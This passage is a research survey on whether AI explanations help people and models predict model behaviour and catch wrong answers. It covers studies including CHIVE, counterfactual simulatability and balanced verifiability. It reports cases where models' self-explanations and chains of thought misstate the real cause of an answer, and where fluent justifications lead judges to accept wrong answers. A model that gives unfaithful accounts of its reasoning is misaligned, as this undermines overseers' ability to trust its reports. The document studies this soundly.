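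Of the 23 people who predicted successfully, only 12 could state the rule. Nine described a wrong rule and two described none. These 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to state it, as people often do with grammar, or they may have found some other cue that worked on these curves. The prediction score doesn't show which, although the difference would matter as soon as the curves changed.

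These experiments suggest that explanations improve prediction when the model's behaviour depends on a few cues that a person can recognise and combine in her head, such as snow in the background or the number of bathrooms. The difference Hase and Bansal found between income records and film reviews fits this account. Every income record has the same fields, so what a person learns about a field from one record applies to the next, whereas two reviews may share few of the words that influence the model. This account is less encouraging for large language models, because their answers rarely depend on one or two visible features.

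### Taking the skill to another system

The test items in these studies resembled the training items and came from the same model. Outside the laboratory, people encounter many models and tend to assume that a new one works like the last. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied the effects of this assumption in *Transferable XAI*. In one version of their experiment, participants learned how an AI system estimated a patient's diabetes risk from facts such as age, weight relative to height, and average blood sugar. They also had to predict the estimates of a related system for heart disease, which used the same facts but weighted them differently. For heart disease, age counted 1.6 times as much, and blood sugar counted about a fifth as much and in the opposite direction.

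In interviews, participants who had no explanation of the second system said they applied what they knew of the first. One described doing mental arithmetic with the first system's weights. This works for facts that both systems treat alike but fails for blood sugar, and the second system's outputs don't show which facts it treats differently. Participants who got a separate explanation for each system had two sets of numbers to memorise, and some mixed them up or forgot them.

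Wang and colleagues' method presented the second system as a list of changes to the first, such as "1.6 times bigger" for age. In the main experiment, with 400 people, those who saw the list were generally best at comparing the two systems' weights. For a pair of air-pollution systems, they also predicted the second system most accurately. A further experiment with 222 people tested systems that used different facts. People who saw the list again predicted the second system better than those who saw separate explanations for air pollution, but the two groups did about equally well for health risks. Some participants found the comparison overwhelming.

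People who learn to predict one system do use what they learned on another, but unless someone points out the differences, they also use it where it doesn't apply. This was a favourable case, because the systems were closely related and had five or six inputs each, and the main score was for predicting a simple weighted sum that approximated the AI system rather than the system itself. Wang and colleagues do not expect their method to work between unrelated subjects, such as house prices and medical diagnosis, or for systems that generate text. A good simulation score is best read as applying to one model on one kind of input, and it may no longer hold after the developer updates the model.

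### Predicting a mistake without recognising it

A person could get a perfect score for predicting a model's answers without knowing which of them are right, and a judge needs to know that too. A participant in the husky experiment who works out that the model calls any animal on snow a wolf can predict all its mistakes, but if she can't tell a husky from a wolf herself, she can't say which answers are the mistakes. Her knowledge is still useful, because she can see that the model's answer is poor evidence and that she should ask someone who knows dogs.

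Seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its mistakes, even when they know something about the subject. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with their apartments. Their model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants saw the model's price and then gave their own estimate. Those who could see the formula, including the $350,000 per bathroom, stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw only a black box. They also estimated the actual selling price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms less accurately. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, found the same pattern.

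The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout. In a later experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Those participants already knew enough about housing to doubt the price of a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms once the note drew their attention to it.

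## Do a language model's explanations of itself help others predict it?

Most of the systems in those experiments could not explain themselves, so a separate method supplied the heatmap, rule or list of weights. A language model can write its own explanation in ordinary prose. This self-explanation may be a chain of thought, written before the answer, or a post-hoc explanation, written after it. Neither is guaranteed to describe what produced the answer. If it does, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model will answer when the question changes. Researchers can test this with counterfactual simulation.

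### Eagles, penguins and pork belly

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to run this test on free-form written explanations. In its opening example, a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers no, both answers are correct, but its explanation has given the reader a false idea of how it decides.

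In one real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. This sensible explanation suggests that GPT-4 would also call pork belly hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered that it is not.

For each explanation of a general-knowledge answer, the researchers had language models write ten new yes-or-no questions that the explanation seemed likely to settle. Three human annotators then judged what answer the explanation implied for each question. At first, annotators disagreed about when an explanation implied an answer. One explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some annotators thought this let them predict the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares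 lifespans. Others objected that the explanation didn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks.

The researchers settled this by defining the task as logical entailment. An annotator made a prediction only if the original question, the model's answer and the explanation together implied one. Annotators could fill gaps with common knowledge, but wherever the explanation was relevant they had to follow it, even if they thought it was wrong. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" therefore implies a yes to "Can pigs use chopsticks?", because pigs are omnivores. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks, so the researchers would drop that question. They scored the remaining questions with two formulas:

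simulation precision = (questions on which the prediction matches the model's answer) ÷ (questions to which the explanation implies an answer)

simulation generality = 1 − (average similarity between pairs of those questions)

If an explanation implies answers to six of the ten questions, and the model gives the implied answer to five of those six, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is also measured because an explanation could have high precision but imply answers only to near-copies of the original question. "Humans do not eat meat" scores higher on generality than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions, even though it is false.

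Precision averaged about 80%, ranging from 77% for GPT-3.5 to 84% for GPT-4's post-hoc explanations, on questions where guessing would give 50%. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations. To check that the measure could detect a bad explanation, Chen and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and made it write an explanation for the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

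The earlier finding that more plausible explanations were no more precise came from comparing four explanations for each question. Plausibility and precision correlated at about 0.02. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so the ratings were not just noise. A reader who picks the most convincing of several explanations would therefore learn no more about the model than one who picks at random.

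The 80% figure has two weaknesses. It excludes questions that the explanation implied no answer to, which were about four in ten of the questions language models wrote. It also isn't compared with a result for readers who saw only the model's original answer.

### Subtracting what the reader could predict anyway

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They gave a second language model, the predictor, an input and the first model's answer to it, and asked how the first model would answer a similar input. The predictor did this once without the explanation and once with it, much as Hase and Bansal's participants had. The researchers then divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

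normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30. The same six-point increase from 50% would give only 0.12, because there was more room to improve. A gain of 1 means that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means that they made predictions worse overall. Because the gain is a net figure, 0.30 could mean that the explanations corrected 30% of the predictor's errors and caused none, or that they corrected half and caused new errors on 4% of all items.

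Most of the inputs came from public tables about subjects such as heart patients, employees and people in a census. A template turned each record into a short description, and the model answered a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the patient had heart disease. For the altered input, the researchers used another real record that differed in at most two features. This avoided the medically impossible patients that a program's edits can produce. A seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit.

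The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of inputs. They used five language models as predictors, four of which were also among the 18. Explanations from all 18 models helped, raising average accuracy from between 64% and 75% to between 70% and 82%, which gives normalized gains of 11% to 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a normalized gain of 35%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because models do not always answer the same question the same way. But for Gemma 3 27B, a predictor that always knew the model's most frequent answer would have reached a normalized gain of 91%, compared with 35% from the explanations.

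For 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though their count includes pairs that the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let the car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Gains were smallest on the moral dilemmas, at 6% on average compared with 43% for diabetes, and Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices made predictions clearly worse (−30%).

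Another experiment tested whether a model's explanation of itself contains anything an outsider could not have written, by replacing each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gain for each model family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
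| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

All five differences are statistically significant, and Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from the outsiders, who knew nothing about the model except its answer, still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what the predictors learned from a self-explanation therefore didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. They probably learned sensible reasons for the answer, such as which symptoms point to heart disease, that any competent model can give.

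Some of the gain also came from cases where the model kept its answer. Predictors wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of these cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. An explanation that argues for the original answer might reduce this error no matter who wrote it.

Stronger predictors benefited less from explanations. The two best gained about 5 percentage points in accuracy, and the other three gained 11 or 12. The two best also gained less as a share of their room for improvement, at a little under a quarter compared with about a third for the others. Without an explanation, the two best were about as accurate (78% and 79%) as the others were with one (77% to 80%).

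### Explaining behaviour that nobody expected

A model that answers questions about heart patients mostly does what one would expect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for behaviour that is harder to explain. Their automated system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
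2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out behaviour that it rates as unexpected.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways. After each edit it runs the model another 30 times, to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's account of the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code that generates random numbers from two settings named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 runs it misstated the range, treating "max" as the upper limit although the arithmetic allowed higher numbers. When the investigator renamed the settings "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs, so the names had caused it.

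The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and dropped the claims in between. The false claims are hard to spot because the investigator had thought those edits promising enough to try.

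They first used the claims to test three tools that translate a model's internal activity into a readable form. An activation oracle answers questions about that activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in free text, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it into labelled features. A strong language model read the conversation, with or without a tool, and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The table gives each predictor's AUC, which measures how well it separated true claims from false ones (guessing gives 0.5), on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B.

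| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. Their outputs usually described both the feature the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Among 479 true claims, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only three cases.

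The autoencoder's output could also mislead the predictor. When a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which nobody had mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder described the activity at that point as being about famous streamers, and xqc is a famous streamer. With this description, the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned toward the correct answer without it.

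Karvonen and colleagues then tested self-explanations from two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They asked each model why it had behaved as it did and gave its explanation to five simulators of different strengths. The explanations did not help any of the simulators predict the model's behavior.

The researchers next trained both models on the investigators' written reports so that the models would explain their own behaviour in the same style. The new explanations were confident and specific, but often wrong. They helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. A strong simulator could already predict well from the conversation alone, so it had more accuracy to lose by relying on them.

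In another test, users asked the smaller model whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly and added their own opinion, which sometimes changed the model's verdict. Before training, the model almost never mentioned the user's opinion when it explained its verdict. After training, it cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of those where it had not. It had learned to cite the opinion without learning when that explanation was true. The larger model did better, at 61% and 31%.

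Training the models to answer yes or no to the claims themselves worked much better. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 AUC of Opus 4.8, even for a kind of conversation that was not in the training data. But the improvement did not seem to require self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed.

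### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included Qwen3-8B, so the choice of models does not explain the difference in results. Its explanations raised accuracy from 72% to 80% on Mayne and colleagues' records but did not help the simulators in the CHIVE test, although only Mayne and colleagues let it reason before answering. Strong simulators gained less than weak ones in both studies, but in the CHIVE test even the weak ones gained nothing from the untrained explanations, so simulator strength does not fully account for the difference either.

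Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the tasks did. A patient record has perhaps ten fields, and the altered version changes one or two, so an explanation that lists the important fields will often mention one that changed. A real conversation can run to hundreds of words, any of which might matter, so the explanation may not mention the phrase the investigator edited.

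How each study chose its cases probably matters at least as much. Mayne and colleagues sampled ordinary records, on which a model mostly acts for ordinary reasons. A sensible explanation of that behaviour is likely to be roughly right even if the model has no insight into itself. This would also explain why outsiders' explanations worked nearly as well. CHIVE keeps only behaviour that surprised the investigator, for which the sensible explanation is likely to be wrong.

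When a user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs. Its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. Someone who read the chain of thought would have predicted no change, and an outside model asked to explain the choice might well have given the same reason.

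If this account is right, the two results are compatible, because self-explanations help in the large majority of cases, where the model behaves normally, and help little or not at all when it behaves strangely. Nobody has tested this directly, for instance by running CHIVE without the step that selects surprising behaviour. An overseer would care most about the strange cases, and Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

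### Simulators that skip the explanation

Neither study's main tests involved people. Chen and colleagues had found some support for using language models instead. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the general-knowledge questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people, and 0.50 between people. But these people had passed a qualifying exam and were following the entailment rule. Agreement about what an explanation implies does not show that people and models would use it in the same way when free to predict as they like.

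A language model can ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* describes tests in which language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. Half the test items were ones the classifier had got wrong, so, as with Hase and Bansal's balanced items, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5.

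On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 after seeing only the task description and class names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Even a simulator that matched all of the classifier's correct answers would have to reproduce 40% of its mistakes to score 0.7. Presumably the same texts are difficult for both the simulators and the classifier. Balancing the items prevents a simulator from scoring well just by answering correctly, but a simulator can still score well if it tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier.

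Adding explanations changed few predictions. For one set of professions, singular value decomposition gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as its main concept for dentists, and treated it as evidence against that label. A sparse autoencoder gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", which is more informative, but both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate a model generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most when the task was hard, such as distinguishing anger from annoyance, and the simulator could not easily rely on its own answer.

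An earlier study tried to stop simulators from solving the task by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that a simulator has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations. To test this fix, the researchers invented an explanation that gives only the real name of the class, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". It beat every genuine method, although it contains nothing about how the classifier decides. A method can therefore do well on the anonymized test by leaking the labels. The researchers recommend including this kind of label-only explanation in any anonymized test, along with more of the classifier's mistakes, harder tasks and several simulators.

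The simulators in these tests were small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones may behave differently. Subtracting a baseline, as Mayne and colleagues did, keeps the explanation from getting credit for what the simulator already knew. It does not correct for a simulator that overlooks a useful explanation, or for an explanation that reveals information about the task rather than the model.

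A chain of thought can reveal a lot of the second kind. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small language models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

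| Explanation | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential text, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential single word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluency did not improve predictions, and chains of thought helped far more than the other explanations. This differs from Chen and colleagues' result and from a comparison by Mayne and colleagues, in which Qwen 3's final explanations helped more than its chains of thought, which were about five times as long.

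Hong and Roth tested how much of the advantage was model-specific by using one model's chain of thought to predict the other two. Llama 3's chain of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and about the other models by 18.2, so about three-quarters of the benefit was not specific to Llama. In one case, GPT-5-mini read in the chain of thought that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer to a question about the Eastern office. Any careful reader could have noticed this omission in the passage.

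They also trained a small model on each kind of explanation and tested it on new questions. Only chains of thought consistently helped. The influential sentences were the second most useful when GPT-5-mini could read them, but they did not show the same advantage in training. Hase and Bansal's results hinted at the same gap between using an explanation while it is available and learning from it.

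### What human readers gained

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the prediction task to people and language models. The 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models often. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation.

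The explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which chance could easily produce. The paper concludes that explanations help people predict the model, but its figures are stronger evidence that explanations make people more confident in their predictions.

Language models seemed to gain much more from the same kind of explanation. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and 15 points for a stronger one, GPT-4.1. However, the judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while people had to choose yes or no. In one typical comparison, the weaker judge read GPT-4's chains of thought:

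| Weaker judge | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it guessed | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Accuracy when it guessed | 84.3% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy counting refusals as errors | 47.6% | 80.7% |

The last row suggests a gain of 33 points. If the judge had guessed more often but no more accurately, its score would still have risen to 77%, which is about 29 of those points. Most of the gain therefore came from guessing more often, and the closest human equivalent of that is the rise in confidence. With GPT-3.5's chains of thought, the same judge's score rose by 23 points on similar questions, while its accuracy when it guessed fell slightly.

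The judges' guesses also matched people's only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A language model's score can show that an explanation contains information a capable reader could use, but it is poor evidence that a person will use it.

The volunteers' notes suggest that they predicted the model best when its explanation stated a criterion that was also relevant to the follow-up question. For example, after reading that only some pupils qualify for free school lunches, one volunteer reasoned that few are guaranteed a lunch. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned, the volunteers had no criterion to apply. In other cases, volunteers who had first guessed correctly changed their minds because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. One volunteer, after reading an explanation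 that compared mail carriers with people in riskier jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

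## Does the explanation help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

A person can predict a model's answer and still not know whether it is right. An overseer usually already has the answer and must decide whether to accept it. Tests of discrimination reproduce that decision by showing people a mixture of right and wrong answers, with or without explanations, and asking them to accept or reject each one. The percentage of correct decisions, which is the obvious score, can go up while people get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

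### How accuracy can hide a loss

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A judge goes through them twice, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 12 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 67% | 69% |
| Hit rate (share of right answers accepted) | 70% | 96% |
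| False-alarm rate (share of wrong answers accepted) | 40% | 93% |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 2 points |
| Balanced accuracy | 65% | 51% |

Her accuracy rises because most of the answers are right, so accepting more of them gains more than it loses. She would do better still, at 70%, by accepting everything unread. Meanwhile, she goes from catching 18 of the 30 wrong answers to catching 2. Balanced accuracy shows the damage because it gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each:

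balanced accuracy = [hit rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

A judge who accepts everything scores 50% on this measure, as does one who guesses.

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, helps to identify what changed in the judge. It assumes that each answer gives her some impression of being right, stronger on average for right answers than for wrong ones, and that she accepts any answer whose impression passes a threshold. An explanation can change how far apart right and wrong answers seem (her sensitivity), or it can move the threshold (her willingness to accept). If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, the formulas are:

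sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative c means that the judge is biased towards accepting answers.

In the example, d′ falls from 0.78 to 0.22 and c from −0.14 to −1.61, so the judge has become less sensitive and much more willing to accept answers. The extra willingness alone would have narrowed the gap. With her original sensitivity, a judge who accepted 67 right answers would also have accepted about 25 wrong ones. A penalty for accepting wrong answers might correct excess willingness, but a judge who has lost sensitivity needs better information. Calibration scores can also miss the difference between sensitivity and willingness.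 *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' confidence in their own answers, reports that a common measure of calibration error cannot by itself distinguish models that differ in sensitivity and bias.

### An explanation in place of the article

In an experiment that resembles the example, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong, because the researchers had also made the model write plausible errors, such as Alberta for a study in Scotland. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer. The hit and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published accuracy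 and acceptance figures.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Hit rate | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Seconds per correct decision | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but people who read explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. They were just as confident in their decisions, at about 4.2 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the system that produced the answers more, although they did not trust the explanations more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

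Unlike the judge in the example, these readers seem to have lost little sensitivity. The group averages give a d′ of about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the paragraphs and 1.8 with the explanation, while c drops from −0.35 with the article to −1.15 with the explanation. These estimates are rough, especially where the hit rate is so close to 100%, but they suggest that the explanations mostly made people accept answers on weaker evidence.

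The instructions may have contributed. Participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. Expecting a check probably made participants more trusting. For some wrong answers, the model produced arguments against the answer anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations, so some of the errors participants caught may have been ones already identified in the explanation.

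### Giving the hard cases equal weight

An explanation deserves little credit when a reader would have accepted the right answer without it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for this. It sorts answers by whether they are right and by what a judge decides about them before seeing the model's justification.

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | What a good justification should do |
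|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accept | Expose the error |
| Wrong | Reject | Leave the judge unconvinced |
| Right | Reject | Win the judge over |
| Right | Accept | Keep the judge's acceptance |

Balanced verifiability (v_bal) is the share of verdicts that are correct when the judge has the justification, averaged equally over the four cells. The equal weights prevent a judge from scoring well just by agreeing with a model that is usually right. They also keep answers that were easy to judge from the start from dominating the score.

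Suppose the judge in the example never takes back an acceptance. With explanations, she still accepts all 12 of the wrong answers she had accepted before (a score of 0) and still rejects 2 of the 18 she had rejected (0.11). She accepts 18 of the 21 right answers she had rejected (0.86) and all 49 she had accepted (1.00). The average of the four scores is 0.49, about what guessing would give.

A score near 0.5 can also mean that the justification had no influence, because a judge who never changes her verdict scores 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. A high score may not be due to the justification either, since a judge might correct some hasty or unlucky first verdicts on a second look without any help. Balanced verifiability does not subtract this improvement, whereas a simulatability gain would.

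Zhu and colleagues tried the task on 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test. Each judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems without justifications and eight with them. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, too small to show that the justifications did harm. These students could evidently judge most of the answers without help, which left little room for the justifications to improve their accuracy. Language models that answered without reasoning first improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with the justifications.

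For the larger comparison, three language models served as judges. They judged each answer first alone, with reasoning allowed, and then with the justification but without reasoning, because their verdicts agreed best with the students' under these settings. Seven models supplied the answers, and the table shows results for four of them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The last four columns give the share of correct verdicts in each cell.

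| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong, first accepted | Wrong, first rejected | Right, first rejected | Right, first accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 0.469 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.962 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.764 | 0.893 | 0.963 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 0.073 | 0.263 | 0.950 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3 | 97.8% | 0.653 | 0.157 | 0.355 | 0.927 | 0.967 |

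The more accurate models score lower on verifiability, and the whole drop comes from cases where the model's answer was wrong. When judges had recognized a wrong Qwen3 answer from the answer alone, they changed their minds about two times in three after reading its justification. The same pattern appeared on the other benchmarks, with some exceptions. For example, on a harder mathematics set, Llama 4 Maverick got 90.3% of answers right and also had the highest verifiability (0.833).

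Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences makes all of a model's answers more fluent, including the wrong ones, which removes cues that would reveal an error. Another explanation is that strong models fail on different questions than weaker ones do. A model that is right 98% of the time probably makes its few errors on the hardest or most ambiguous questions, or on questions where the answer key is wrong. Separating the two explanations would require comparing justifications for the same wrong answers.

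A lower score also doesn't mean that more errors get through. A judge who accepted all of Qwen3's answers would accept about two wrong ones per hundred. Llama3.1-8B made many more errors, and the judges missed at least about a quarter of them, or five or more per hundred answers. But Qwen3's explanations still give the judge little help in finding the few errors it makes.

### Readers who cannot work out the answer

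Most participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues could not solve the examination problems themselves. Besides the groups that saw only the answer or an argument for it, one group read DeepSeek R1's full reasoning, another read a short summary of that reasoning, and a third read a dual explanation, in which a second model argued for and against the answer in up to 250 words for each side. Each group had about 25 people and made about 200 judgements.

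| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | – |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 64.0% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 72.4% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 56.5% |

(The paper's other tables differ from these figures by about a point.)

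In Palod and colleagues' figures, all four kinds of explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the full reasoning improved it as much as the dual explanation did. These figures don't support their conclusion that only the dual explanation genuinely helped.

Unlike the full reasoning, the dual explanation did not make people more willing to accept answers. Its readers accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. Readers of the full reasoning accepted 64.5%. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 0.16 without an explanation to 0.54 with the dual explanation and 0.57 with the full reasoning. The threshold for accepting an answer stayed at −0.19 with the dual explanation but dropped to −0.39 with the full reasoning. An overseer who worries more about missed errors than needless rejections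 should therefore prefer the dual explanation.

These results all come from small groups. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, the odds of a correct judgement were 0.72 times as high without an explanation as with the dual explanation (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.97). But a plain comparison of the percentages gives the dual explanation an advantage of 7.3 points, with an interval that includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0). The strongest result is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the dual explanation (1.11 to 2.70). It is unclear whether the dual explanation reduced wrong acceptances compared with no explanation.

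One problem, which asks for the value of an integral, shows how an argument against an answer could help. The model's answer, π²/4 − 2, was correct. The argument against it mostly listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error in a particular step that would give π²/4 + 2, another of the options. A reader who remembers some calculus now knows which line to check. For someone who remembers none, the argument only adds doubt, and it would sound much the same if the answer were wrong.

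After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Based on the published percentages, readers of the full reasoning accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones when they found it helpful, compared with about 53% and 22% when they did not. Nearly all of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from cases where the reasoning did not seem to help. Perhaps reasoning that was hard to follow was a useful warning sign, or perhaps people who had just rejected an answer were reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. The pattern reversed with the dual explanation. People accepted right answers about 27 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they found it helpful, and about 2 points more often when they did not.

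### Persuasive stories and open evidence

If explanations can raise willingness without adding information, a more persuasive explanation might do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants used a table of facts about a person to judge either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult's income was above a threshold. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

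Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that it would fall as the explanations became more persuasive. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came with none. The extremely persuasive explanation had less effect on how often people followed the AI, possibly because its exaggerated language put them off, and it slowed their decisions.

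People with explanations followed a mostly correct system more often, but their accuracy did not rise. An exploratory analysis by Marusich and colleagues suggests why. Their rate of following wrong predictions rose at least as much as their rate of following right ones. Because the analysis was exploratory, it is weaker evidence than the main results. But it fits the material, because the model had written its explanations from the same kind of facts that participants could already read in the table. An explanation could show them which facts to emphasise, but it gave them nothing new to test the prediction against.

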